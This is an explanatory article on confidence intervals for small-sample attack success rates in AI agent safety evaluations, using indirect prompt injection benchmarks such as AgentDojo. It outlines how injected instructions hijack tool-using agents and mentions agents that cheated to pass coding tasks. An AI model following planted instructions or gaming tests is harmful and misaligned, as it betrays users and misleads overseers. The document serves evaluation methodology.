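# The Wilson interval and the limits of forty task pairs per cell in AI safety evaluations

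## What a cell of forty task pairs measures

The Wilson interval, which Edwin B. Wilson published in 1927, puts a range of uncertainty around an observed proportion, such as the share of attacks that succeed against an AI system. It is more reliable than the usual textbook formula when the sample is small or the observed rate is close to 0% or 100%. Safety evaluations of AI agents now produce many such proportions. An agent here is a language model connected to tools, so that it can read a user's mail, pay bills or book hotels. Evaluators attack the agent in several languages and with several defences in place, then report one success rate for each combination, often from only a few dozen trials.

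### A single trial

The attack is usually an indirect prompt injection. The attacker has no direct access to the agent, so they plant an instruction in something the agent will read while working, such as an email or a web page. The planted text reaches the model through the same channel as everything else. The model cannot reliably tell data from commands, so it may follow the instruction.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that much of the later work uses. It simulates four environments: an office workspace, a Slack chat server, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has a list of user tasks, ordinary requests such as summarising the appointments on a given day, and a list of injection tasks, attackers' goals such as emailing a security code to an outside address. A task pair is one user task combined with one injection task. To run a pair,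 the evaluator places the injected text where the agent will come across it and gives the agent the user's request. Two short programs then check what the agent wrote and did, one for the user's task and one for the attacker's, and each returns yes or no. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge too.

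A cell is one combination of model, language and defence. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, write its attack success rate as the mean of a variable y that equals 1 when the agent carries out the attacker's task and 0 when it does not. Utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes, is also a mean, but it can rest on fewer distinct tasks than the number of trials suggests. For example, forty task pairs may come from eight user tasks crossed with five injection tasks, which gives only eight distinct tasks for measuring utility.

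All the statistics make the large assumption that those zeros and ones are correct, and no confidence interval allows for errors in them. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) scored the same recorded runs under two rules. The success rate was 21.7% when any use of the attacker's chosen tool counted as a success, and 1.2% when the tool call also needed the right arguments. In a cell of forty, that is the difference between about nine successes and one or none. An agent's inaction can also distort a score. *Render Before Reading* (2026) found no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default prompt, but the traces showed the agent often putting off vaguely specified financial actions, so the researchers added a prompt telling it to act without asking for clarification.

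### From 949 task pairs to forty

AgentDojo had 97 user tasks and 629 task pairs at its release. Version 1.2.1 has 949 pairs, and the whole increase is in Workspace, according to the breakdown by environment in *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026). Workspace now supplies 59% of the pairs, up from 38%, so it has more weight in an overall rate from the newer version.

Running all 949 pairs can take a lot of computation. *CapLite* (2026), which compares defences for small language models, ran every pair for each model and defence. Two of the existing defences, Progent and IPIGuard, used more than 60,000 tokens (word fragments read or written by the model) per episode. At 60,000 tokens per episode, one full pass uses about 57 million tokens.

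Adaptive attacks, which rewrite the injection until it works, require many more episodes. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for training models to resist injections. Its attacker may try up to 800 injections on each task pair, and each try is a complete agent episode, so 949 pairs could take 759,200 episodes. *SecPO* instead uses 80 pairs, the same subset as *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues), which lowers the maximum to 64,000. A pair counts as broken if any try succeeds.

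| Environment | User tasks | Pairs, 2024 release | Pairs, v1.2.1 | Subset in Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 240 | 560 | 48 (8 × 6) |
| Slack | 21 | 105 | 105 | 20 (5 × 4) |
| Travel | 20 | 140 | 140 | 12 (3 × 4) |
| Banking | 16 | 144 | 144 | 0 |
| Total | 97 | 629 | 949 | 80 |

This subset omits Banking, and its Workspace part consists of the first eight user tasks and the first six injection tasks in the benchmark's numbering. Other papers use different subsets. *AutoDojo* (2026) keeps Banking and drops Workspace, where long documents left its agents unable to complete any task. The static tests in *Render Before Reading* use 130 pairs from all four environments. *Learning to Inject* (2026) uses 949 pairs for three models but only 144 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two papers can therefore both report an "AgentDojo attack success rate" and have few task pairs in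 common.

Testing in several languages divides the budget further. In a joint testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), government AI safety institutes translated agent benchmarks from English into eight languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) used five translations to test guards, which are separate models that judge whether an agent's next action is safe. If a team tests in English plus five translations, and runs each language with no defence and with each of three defences, it has 24 cells to fill. A budget of as many trials as one full pass of AgentDojo gives each cell 39 or 40. Running all 949 pairs in every cell would take 22,776 episodes, or nearly 1.4 billion tokens per model at the rate above.

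Some published cells are smaller still. *The Framing Gap* (2026), a study of injections that leak private data, has 20 trials per cell in its main experiments and 10 in a wider sweep. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which studies attacks that poison an agent's long-term memory, spreads 200 samples over 20 languages, or ten per language. Other cells are larger. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) crosses 16 user tasks with 9 injection goals, for 144 cases per type of attack. Forty is an example size that falls within this range and makes the arithmetic easy, and it isn't taken from any particular study.

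With forty task pairs, each pair accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the observed rate, so the rate can take only 41 values from 0% to 100%. A drop from 15% to 10% means that two fewer attacks out of forty succeeded.

### Two meanings of "paired"

A task pair, as above, is one user task and one injection task run together as a single trial. Sakib and colleagues also call their experiment paired, and mean something else by it: they ran the same task pairs under two conditions, with the injected text placed once in a tool's output and once in the tool's description. The name for that here is a matched comparison, and "pair" always means the single trial. (A few papers also speak of pairs when they set a harmful input beside a harmless version of it, as Peng and colleagues do in their training data.)

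### The binomial model

Suppose that 4 of 40 attacks succeed. The observed rate is 10%, but the number of interest is the rate that the agent would show over a very long run of similar trials. Call that true rate p. The standard model linking the two is the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of exactly k successes in n trials as

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k trials out of n. The model assumes that the evaluator fixed n in advance, that every trial has two possible outcomes and the same p, and that no trial influences another.

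If an agent's true success rate is 10%, a cell of forty will show exactly four successes only about 21% of the time. The count will be between two and six in 82% of repetitions, giving a reported rate between 5% and 15%. It will be zero or one about 8% of the time, and seven or more about 10% of the time. Two teams could therefore test this agent competently and publish rates of 2.5% and 17.5%.

Some task pairs are easier to attack than others, so *Learning to Inject* describes AgentDojo outcomes as Poisson-binomial, the distribution that results when each trial has its own probability. For a fixed set of independent trials, the number of successes then varies less than a binomial model with the same average probability predicts. If the attack always succeeds on four pairs in a cell and never on the other thirty-six, every rerun gives exactly 10%, and the only uncertainty is whether other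 pairs would behave like these forty. If the evaluator had drawn the forty at random from a large pool, the binomial model would be correct however unequal the pairs were, because each draw would have the same chance p of producing a success.

The meaning of p therefore depends on where the randomness comes from. Sakib and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from the model's choice of words, so rerunning the same pairs would add little information. An interval is then mainly useful for estimating the rate on pairs that nobody ran. The 80 pairs in *SecPO* were not drawn at random, so using an interval computed from them requires judging that they resemble the attacks of interest. Pairs are probably not independent either, since those that share a user task or an injection task tend to succeed or fail together. Similarly, the 1,220 agent steps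 in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* come from only 58 distinct user instructions.

### Confidence intervals and coverage

A confidence interval is a lower and an upper limit for the true rate p, computed by a rule from the count k and the number of trials n. The rule's coverage is the probability that its limits enclose p, over imagined repetitions of the whole experiment. A 95% rule is meant to have 95% coverage. That figure describes the rule over many uses, not the probability that p lies inside the one interval a paper prints.

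Coverage at n = 40 is uneven because there are only 41 possible counts and hence 41 possible intervals. For the earlier agent with a true rate of 10%, a rule whose intervals contain 10% whenever the count is from one to seven has coverage of 94.3%, the sum of the binomial probabilities of those counts. If the rule is widened slightly so that the interval for eight successes also includes 10%, coverage jumps to 97.0%. Such jumps occur across the whole range of true rates, and much of the debate over which interval to use concerns how to handle them.

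*Learning to Inject* reports a 23.6% success rate for one attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash over 949 pairs, with a 95% interval from 21.0% to 26.4%. An interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so the same rate in a cell of forty pairs would have an interval about five times as wide, or about 26 percentage points.

### A rate, a difference, an interaction

The simplest claim is about one cell, for example that attacks in Swahili succeed 10% of the time with a given defence. A claim that the defence lowers the success rate in Swahili is about the difference between two cells, with and without the defence. A claim that the defence helps less in Swahili than in English is about an interaction, which is a difference of differences and needs four cells.

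Sakib and colleagues found a very large interaction. Moving the same injected text from a tool's output to its description raised average attack success on Gemini 3 Flash from 8.8% to 74.6%, a gain of 65.8 points, but lowered it on GPT-4.1 from 54.9% to 6.8%, a loss of 48.1 points. The two effects differ by 113.9 points. Language effects may be much smaller, and each additional cell in a comparison adds noise. With forty trials per cell and true rates near 10%, the standard error of a single rate (the typical distance between the observed and the true value) is 4.7 points. It rises to 6.7 points for a difference between two independent cells and 9.5 points for an interaction among four. Matched comparisons can be more precise because the evaluator can look directly at the discordant pairs, those whose outcome changed from one cell to the other.

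*SecPO* reports an attack success rate of 8.8% (7 of 80 task pairs) for its trained model, against 78.8% (63 of 80) for an earlier defence called Meta-SecAlign. That difference is clear whichever interval is used. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 11.3% (9 of 80), and Chen and colleagues conclude that their model matches its security. They may be right, but a difference of two pairs in eighty is also compatible with a true gap of several points in either direction, so the result is weak evidence that the two models are equally secure.

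Statisticians and evaluators disagree about what to report beside such numbers. Some favour approximate intervals, such as the Wilson interval, which are fairly short and have coverage close to 95% on average, though it falls below 95% for some true rates. Others want a guarantee that coverage never falls below 95% and accept wider intervals to get it. Bayesian models start from a stated prior belief about p and can use data from one cell to inform the estimates for others. They give a probability that p lies in a given range, which is what many readers wrongly think a confidence interval gives. Some evaluators draw no inferences from part of their results. *The Framing Gap* gives Wilson intervals but treats its pooled rates as descriptive, on the grounds that such an interval captures only one of three sources of variation and omits others, such as the wording of the attack.

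## The normal approximation and the Wilson interval

The simplest way to put error bars on an evaluation result is to estimate its standard error and extend the bars about two standard errors on either side of the result. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this for language model evaluations. It treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions that test the same skill, so the average score on the benchmark estimates the average over the population. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores has a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution, even if every score is a zero or a one.

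A normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, which gives the interval

average ± 1.96 × SE, where SE = √(variance of the scores / n)

When every score is 0 or 1, the variance is p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the observed rate, and the interval becomes

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

This is the Wald interval, the one in most introductory textbooks.

### One method for many kinds of result

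The attraction of Miller's approach is that one calculation serves for almost everything an evaluator reports. A benchmark may give partial credit, with scores anywhere between 0 and 1, and the first formula still works because it needs only the variance of the scores. If two laboratories each publish a rate and its standard error, a reader can compare them without seeing the underlying data, since the standard error of the difference is

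SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

This works even if the laboratories ran different questions. If they ran the same ones, an analyst with the full results can subtract the two scores question by question and apply the first formula to the differences, which usually gives a smaller standard error. For related groups of questions, Miller adds a term for the correlation within each group. The same quantities go into his formula for how many questions an evaluation needs.

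Evaluators often estimate standard errors by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed scores and measuring how much the average varies. Miller considers this unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. He advises printing the standard error in parentheses under each score and stating the number of questions.

The normal approximation works well for large benchmarks. Miller applies the central limit theorem to evaluations with "a large number of questions", and in a worked example he finds that detecting a three-point difference between two models takes about 969 independent questions. He therefore suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. At that size, the choice of interval matters little unless the rate is extreme. With 100 successes in 1,000 trials, the Wald interval runs from 8.1% to 11.9% and the Wilson interval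 from 8.3% to 12.0%.

### The Wald interval at forty trials

A cell of forty is far smaller than 1,000, and the rates in safety evaluations are often close to zero because a good defence stops most attacks. If none of the forty attacks succeeds, p̂ and the estimated standard error are both 0, so the Wald interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if it were certain that no attack could ever succeed. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) points out the same problem for samples with no positive cases, which can easily come from a population that contains positives. For example, if an agent's true attack success rate is 2%, forty independent attacks will all fail about 45% of the time.

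With one success in forty, the observed rate is 2.5% and the standard error is 2.5 points, so the interval runs from −2.3% to 7.3%. The lower limit is also negative for two and three successes. Cutting the interval off at zero makes it look sensible but doesn't change its coverage, since no true rate is negative.

For the agent with a true rate of 2%, the Wald interval contains that rate only if there are one to four successes. With no successes, the interval is the single point 0%, and with five, its lower limit is already 2.3%. The probability of getting one to four successes is 55.3%, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only that often.

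These misses are nearly all in the same direction. At a true rate of 2%, the interval lies entirely below the truth 44.6% of the time and entirely above it 0.1% of the time. At a true rate of 10%, the figures are 8.0% and 0.5%. A low observed count produces a small estimated standard error, so the interval is narrowest in cells where, by chance, too few attacks succeeded. The method therefore understates the risk far more often than it overstates it, which is the worse error in a safety evaluation.

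Bootstrapping doesn't solve this. If all forty outcomes are zero, every sample drawn from them is also all zeros, and the bootstrap interval again runs from 0% to 0%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, compared interval methods by simulation for text classifiers, with samples of 10 to 250 and true rates from 50% to 95%. The Wald interval and the basic percentile bootstrap were the least accurate. To fix the bootstrap, she adds one or two artificial successes and as many artificial failures to the data before resampling, which is close to what the Wilson formula does.

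Textbooks usually attach a condition to the Wald interval. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, collected the conditions from eleven popular texts. A typical one requires that the expected numbers of successes and failures, np and n(1 − p), both be at least five, or ten in stricter versions. An evaluator cannot check this because p is unknown. Meeting the condition also doesn't ensure 95% coverage. A true rate of 50% in a cell of forty gives twenty expected successes and twenty expected failures, which meets even the strict version, yet the Wald interval's coverage is only 91.9%. Brown and colleagues also proved that however large n becomes, coverage can fall to 87.5% or lower for some true rate that meets the "at least five" condition, and to 92.6% or lower for some rate that meets the "at least ten" condition.

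### Inverting the score test

The Wald interval estimates the standard error once, at the observed rate, and uses that estimate in both directions. Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*, instead calculated the standard error at each possible true rate. The spread of the results depends on the true rate, so an agent that succumbs to 20% of attacks produces more variable counts than one that succumbs to 2%. Judging whether a true rate of 20% could plausibly have produced the observed result therefore requires the standard error for a rate of 20%.

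The score test does this. Take a candidate value p for the true rate and compare its distance from the observed rate with the standard error at p. The test accepts the candidate at the 5% level if

|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96

The Wald test has p̂ in place of p under the square root and is otherwise the same.

When a cell has no successes in forty, the observed rate is 0%. If the candidate rate is 2%, the standard error is 2.2 points, and the permitted distance is 1.96 times that, or 4.3 points. The observed rate is 2 points away, so 2% is a plausible true rate. If the candidate is 10%, the standard error is 4.7 points and the permitted distance is 9.3 points. The observed rate is 10 points away, so the test rejects 10%. The highest acceptable rate must lie between 2% and 10%.

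The Wilson interval is the set of all candidates that the test accepts. Statisticians call this inverting the test. Trying candidates one at a time is unnecessary, because squaring both sides of the inequality gives a quadratic in p:

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² × p(1 − p)/n

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in p gives

(1 + z²/n) × p² − (2p̂ + z²/n) × p + p̂² ≤ 0

The coefficient of p² is positive, so the expression is negative between its two roots, and these roots are the limits of the interval. The usual formula for the roots of a quadratic then gives

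limits = [p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here is the calculation for four successes in forty. The observed rate is 0.1 and z²/n is 3.8415/40 = 0.09604, so the quadratic is

1.09604 × p² − 0.29604 × p + 0.01 ≤ 0

The quantity under the square root in the quadratic formula is 0.29604² − 4 × 1.09604 × 0.01 = 0.04380, and its square root is 0.20927. The roots are (0.29604 − 0.20927)/2.19207 = 0.0396 and (0.29604 + 0.20927)/2.19207 = 0.2305. The 95% Wilson interval therefore runs from 4.0% to 23.1%.

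Substituting the limits back into the test confirms the result and shows why the interval is lopsided. At a true rate of 23.1%, the standard error is 6.7 points, and the observed 10% is 1.96 standard errors below the true rate. At a true rate of 4.0%, the standard error is only 3.1 points, and the observed 10% is 1.96 standard errors above. The upper limit is therefore 13.1 points from the observed rate, while the lower limit is only 6.0 points away. The Wald interval for the same count, 0.7% to 19.3%, extends 9.3 points each way.

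### The pull towards 50%

The midpoint of the Wilson interval for 4/40 is 13.5%, although the observed rate is 10%. Kahouadji (2025), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals*, writes the midpoint as a weighted average:

midpoint = [n/(n + z²)] × p̂ + [z²/(n + z²)] × ½

With forty trials, the center of the Wilson interval is a weighted average of the observed rate, with a weight of 91.2%, and one half, with a weight of 8.8%. This is the same as adding z² (about 3.84) imaginary trials, half of them successes. According to Kahouadji, Wilson was inspired by Laplace's law of succession, an eighteenth-century rule that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before computing a proportion.

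The midpoint of the Wilson interval is pulled towards 50% because the standard error grows as p moves towards one half, so the interval extends further in that direction. The derivation does not assume that attack success rates tend to be near 50%. The observed rate is still the estimate to report, so a paper that finds four successes in forty should give 10%, with 4.0% to 23.1% as the interval.

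The table gives both intervals for a range of counts at n = 40.

| Successes | Observed rate | Wald interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 8.8% |
| 1 | 2.5% | −2.3% to 7.3% | 0.4% to 12.9% |
| 2 | 5% | −1.8% to 11.8% | 1.4% to 16.5% |
| 3 | 7.5% | −0.7% to 15.7% | 2.6% to 19.9% |
| 4 | 10% | 0.7% to 19.3% | 4.0% to 23.1% |
| 6 | 15% | 3.9% to 26.1% | 7.1% to 29.1% |
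| 8 | 20% | 7.6% to 32.4% | 10.5% to 34.8% |
| 10 | 25% | 11.6% to 38.4% | 14.2% to 40.2% |
| 20 | 50% | 34.5% to 65.5% | 35.2% to 64.8% |

For counts above twenty, subtracting the limits for the number of failures from 100% gives the interval. Thirty-six successes give 76.9% to 96.0%, and forty give 91.2% to 100%. Wilson limits never fall outside the range from 0% to 100%.

Even the Wilson interval is wide with forty task pairs per cell. A cell in which no attack succeeded is compatible with a true rate of 8%, and a cell with a 10% success rate is compatible with true rates from about 4% to 23%. The intervals for four and eight successes, or 10% and 20%, overlap for more than half their length.

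Near the middle of the range, the Wilson interval is shorter than the Wald interval. At 20/40 the Wilson interval is 29.6 points wide and the Wald interval is 31.0. *Construction of Confidence Intervals* (2018) notes a similar result at n = 100, where the Wald interval has the greater maximum length but lower coverage. The Wilson interval's better coverage therefore isn't simply due to greater width. Thomas Santner, commenting on the article by Brown and colleagues, attributed the Wald interval's problems to its excessive length and misplaced centre.

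In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) counted how many of the coding tasks that agents passed were passed by cheating. They put 95% Wilson intervals on cells of roughly this size, including one with 4 confirmed cases in 36 tasks and one with none in 96. The Wilson formula gives 4.4% to 25.3% for the first and 0% to 3.8% for the second, for which the Wald interval would have zero width.

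All these figures are for an unlimited pool of possible trials. If an evaluator draws forty task pairs at random from AgentDojo's 949 and wants to know only the rate on those 949, the uncertainty is slightly smaller, because the evaluator has already observed part of the population. *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (O'Neill, 2021) extends the interval to such cases. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where n is the sample size and N is the size of the pool. This reduces the standard error by about 2% for forty pairs out of 949, and by about 15% for forty out of the 140 pairs in the Travel environment. The correction isn't appropriate when evaluators use the forty pairs to represent attacks outside the benchmark, as they usually do.

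### Why coverage oscillates

The following table gives the coverage of both intervals in cells of forty at several true rates.

| True rate | Wald coverage | Wilson coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44% | 16.2% | 83.8% |
| 1% | 33.1% | 93.9% |
| 2% | 55.3% | 95.4% |
| 5% | 86.8% | 95.2% |
| 10% | 91.4% | 94.3% |
| 20% | 90.5% | 92.8% |
| 50% | 91.9% | 96.2% |

Coverage does not rise or fall steadily in either column. It jumps whenever the true rate passes an endpoint of the interval for one of the possible counts, as in the earlier example at 10%. Between jumps it changes gradually, because the probability of each count changes smoothly with the true rate.

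When the true rate is 50%, a small difference in the limits separates good coverage from bad. For fourteen successes, the Wald interval has an upper limit of 49.8% and narrowly excludes the true rate, while the Wilson interval has an upper limit of 50.5% and narrowly includes it. The same is true in reverse at the lower limit for twenty-six successes. These two counts have a combined probability of 4.2%, which accounts for the whole gap between the Wald interval's coverage of 91.9% and the Wilson interval's 96.2%, apart from rounding.

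The Wald interval's coverage also fluctuates when the true rate is fixed and the number of trials changes. Brown and colleagues computed its exact coverage for many combinations of the number of trials, n, and the true rate, p, and found that adding trials can lower it. At a true rate of 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 trials, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. They call the favourable combinations "lucky" and the unfavourable ones "unlucky". At n = 100, coverage is 95.2% if the true rate is 10.6% but 91.1% if it is 10.7%, and an evaluator could not know which rate applied.

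Their most striking example is a true rate of 0.5%. The Wald interval's coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at n = 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at n = 592, because the interval for a single success just reaches 0.5% with 591 trials and falls just short with 592. Coverage recovers to 94.8% at n = 953 and drops to 85.2% at n = 954, when the interval for two successes also falls short. A full pass of AgentDojo has 949 task pairs, just below that second drop. Even a large benchmark therefore doesn't make the Wald interval safe if the defence pushes the attack success rate below 1%.

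Some oscillation is unavoidable for any rule that assigns one fixed interval to each count. A rule that added a random element could avoid it, but would give two evaluators with identical data different intervals. Brown and colleagues attribute most of the coverage error of two-sided intervals to the discreteness of the counts and a smaller share to the skewness of the binomial distribution. A better method can make the oscillation smaller and keep it centred on 95%.

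The Wilson interval does well by that standard. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* gives mean coverage over all true rates for samples of twenty as 95.3% for Wilson and 85.1% for Wald. An average can hide true rates where coverage is poor, so Brown and colleagues also calculated the minimum coverage once the expected numbers of successes and failures both reach a threshold. As n grows very large, this minimum is 92.0% for Wilson and 86.0% for Wald if both expected numbers are at least one, and 93.6% and 87.0% if both are at least five. Coverage with forty trials can be slightly lower than these limits. The table shows 92.8% for the Wilson interval at a true rate of 20%, where a cell has eight expected successes.

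The follow-up paper *Confidence intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2002) reaches the same conclusion by algebra. It derives approximations for the coverage and expected length of five intervals. The Wilson interval's coverage fluctuates around the nominal level, and its expected length is shorter than the Wald interval's except when p is near 0 or 1, where the Wald interval is so short that it often misses p.

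### The advice for small samples

For small samples, Brown and colleagues' 2001 article recommended either the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian interval that behaves very similarly. For larger samples, they preferred the Agresti–Coull interval, a simplification of Wilson's. In its best-known form, the analyst adds two successes and two failures to the data and then applies the Wald formula.

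The article divides small samples from large ones at n = 40 but is inconsistent about which group 40 belongs to. The introduction recommends Wilson or Jeffreys for "40 or less" and Agresti–Coull for n > 40. The conclusion keeps the first recommendation but changes the second to n ≥ 40, so both apply to a cell of exactly forty.

The choice between the Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals hardly matters here. For four successes in forty, the add-four version of Agresti–Coull gives 3.5% to 23.8%, and Wilson gives 4.0% to 23.1%. Brown and colleagues considered the intervals comparable for larger samples and chose Agresti–Coull for them because it is the easiest to explain and remember. In a comment printed with the article, Agresti and Coull said that they preferred the Wilson interval for statistical practice and their own for teaching elementary courses.

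Ease of hand calculation matters little when software runs the evaluations. The add-four interval also has a disadvantage near zero, where many of the rates of interest fall. With no successes in forty, it gives −1.6% to 10.7%, so the lower limit is again negative and the upper limit is about two points higher than Wilson's.

Kahouadji still favours the add-four interval. He simulated 1,000 samples for every combination of sample sizes from 1 to 100 and true rates from 1% to 99%, and counted the combinations with estimated coverage of at least 95%. The Wald interval met this criterion in 14% of them, the Wilson interval in 61% and the add-four interval in 75%. This is strong evidence against the Wald interval, but weaker evidence for ranking add-four above Wilson, because the criterion counts 94.9% coverage as a failure and 99.9% as a success, which favours intervals that are too wide. At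 n = 40 and a true rate of 10%, the Wilson interval's 94.3% coverage counts as a failure. With 1,000 samples per combination, the estimated coverage also has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so combinations close to 95% can fall on either side by chance.

### Where the Wilson interval fails

The coverage of the 95% Wilson interval can fall well below 95% when the true rate is very close to 0% or 100%. In a cell of forty, the interval for one success begins at 0.443%. If the true rate is just below that, only the interval for zero successes contains it. Zero successes then occur with probability 83.7%, which is also the coverage. Once the true rate passes 0.443%, the interval for one success contains it too, and the coverage jumps to 98.6%.

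Coverage also dips just below the points where the intervals for two and three successes begin, to 89.4% near a true rate of 1.4% and 91.6% near 2.6%. More data does not remove the deepest dip, but only moves it closer to a true rate of zero. Brown and colleagues locate it at a true rate of about 0.1765/n, where coverage approaches 83.8% as n grows. For n = 40 that rate is 0.44%, which agrees with the direct calculation.

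The practical effect of a miss depends on its direction. If an agent's true attack success rate is 0.44%, at least one of the forty attacks succeeds about 16% of the time, and the interval then begins above the true rate. The evaluator concludes that the agent is more vulnerable than it is. With a single success, the error at the lower end is tiny, since the interval begins at 0.443%. The upper limit of 12.9% reasonably describes which rates one success in forty can rule out.

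The opposite error, an interval that lies entirely below the true rate, can happen in a cell of forty only if the true rate is above 8.8%, because the lowest possible upper limit, the one for zero successes, is 8.8%. An agent with a true rate just above that has a 2.6% chance of resisting all forty attacks, close to the 2.5% that a 95% interval is meant to allow on each side. For true rates up to 25%, the risk of understating the rate never goes much above 3%. The Wald interval understates a true rate of 2% about 45% of the time. At low attack success rates, then, the Wilson interval's errors are overstatements, which are less dangerous than the Wald interval's understatements.

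The error runs in the opposite direction when the true rate is close to 100%. If an attack succeeds on 99.56% of trials, a single failure in forty gives a Wilson interval that ends just below the true rate, so the interval understates the attack's success. Few decisions would depend on whether an attack succeeds 99.5% or 99.6% of the time. Similarly, the utility interval for an agent that completes nearly every user task may lie slightly too low.

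Combining the two directions of error also hides some imbalance at rates away from the extremes. At a true rate of 10%, the Wilson interval lies above the true rate 4.2% of the time and below it 1.5% of the time. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the Wilson interval's errors on each side partly cancel in the two-sided coverage, and they take no firm position on whether a good interval should be accurate on each side separately. The imbalance matters to anyone who quotes only the upper limit, for example to claim that an attack success rate is below some threshold. At low rates, it makes such a claim more cautious than the nominal level implies.

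Brown and colleagues also offer a correction for the dips in coverage. For samples under fifty, it lowers the bottom limit for one and two successes and makes the mirror-image change near 100%. In a cell of forty, the lower limit falls from 0.44% to 0.13% for one success and from 1.4% to 0.9% for two. This removes the two deepest dips. In their reply to the commentators, Brown and colleagues were lukewarm about the correction, since others would have worked as well and it makes the method harder to explain. For attack success rates, it affects only how close to zero the lower limit goes, which rarely changes a conclusion about safety.

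George Casella raised a more basic objection in his comment on the article, that an interval with 84% coverage anywhere should not be labeled "95%". He wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Christopher Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta agreed with him that coverage should never fall below the stated level. The Clopper-Pearson interval is the best-known one that meets this requirement. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) places it at the conservative end of the range, with Wald at the liberal end and Wilson and Agresti–Coull between them.

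Brown and colleagues replied that most statistical models are only approximately true, so their coverage is approximate too, and that guaranteeing a minimum coverage makes the intervals longer and therefore less precise. They granted that the binomial model is something of an exception, since it holds almost exactly in some applications. If the trials in a cell of forty task pairs are not independent, the model does not hold that closely, and coverage of at least 95% is no longer guaranteed.

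## Exact intervals and the meaning of zero successful attacks

Casella's objection applies especially to safety figures. Someone deciding whether to let an agent read customers' email has one agent with one true attack success rate, and cannot know whether that rate lies in one of the dips in coverage. Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly (2021) argue in *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that methods with such dips do not produce confidence intervals at all, because the definition requires coverage of at least the stated level at every true rate. According to Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, some regulators insist on intervals that meet this definition, which statisticians call "exact". The word refers to the guarantee, and the actual coverage of an exact 95% interval is usually above 95%.

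### Building the interval from two tails

The Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934, is by far the most widely used exact interval. Like the Wilson interval, it consists of the true rates that a test would not reject, but the test uses binomial probabilities directly instead of a normal approximation. For x successes in n trials, the limits of the 95% interval are the rates p_L and p_U that satisfy

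P(x or more successes, if the true rate is p_L) = 2.5%

P(x or fewer successes, if the true rate is p_U) = 2.5%

The lower limit is 0% if there are no successes, and the upper limit is 100% if every trial succeeds.

Take four successes in forty. If the true rate were 20%, four or fewer successes would occur 7.6% of the time, so 20% stays in the interval. Raising the candidate rate makes such a low count less likely, and the probability reaches 2.5% at a rate of 23.7%. In the other direction, a true rate of 5% would give four or more successes 13.8% of the time, and this probability falls to 2.5% at a rate of 2.8%. The interval therefore runs from 2.8% to 23.7%. Software finds the limits from the beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1:

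p_L = the 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1)

p_U = the 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

The guarantee follows from how the interval is constructed. The interval lies entirely below the true rate p only if a rate of p would give the observed count or a lower one less than 2.5% of the time. Let m be the highest count that meets this condition. The interval then lies below p exactly when the count is m or less, and the probability of that is under 2.5% by the definition of m. The same argument limits the probability that the interval lies above p to 2.5%, so the total probability that the interval misses p never exceeds 5%, whatever p is.

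For an agent with a true rate of 10%, the interval falls entirely below the true rate only if no attack succeeds, and entirely above it only if nine or more succeed. Each happens 1.5% of the time, so coverage is 97.0%. Coverage cannot be brought down to exactly 95%, because if the interval also fell below 10% after one success, it would be too low 8.0% of the time.

Coverage is higher still at low rates. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit is never below 8.8%, its value for zero successes. When the true rate is under 8.8%, the interval therefore cannot fall entirely below the true rate, and coverage is at least 97.5%. At a true rate of 2%, coverage is 99.2%. Just below 0.44%, where the Wilson interval's coverage is lowest, Clopper-Pearson coverage is 98.6%.

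### The price in width

| Successes out of 40 | Wilson interval | Clopper-Pearson interval | Extra width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 8.8% | 0% to 8.8% | less than 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.4% to 12.9% | 0.06% to 13.2% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4.0% to 23.1% | 2.8% to 23.7% | 1.8 |
| 20 | 35.2% to 64.8% | 33.8% to 66.2% | 2.8 |

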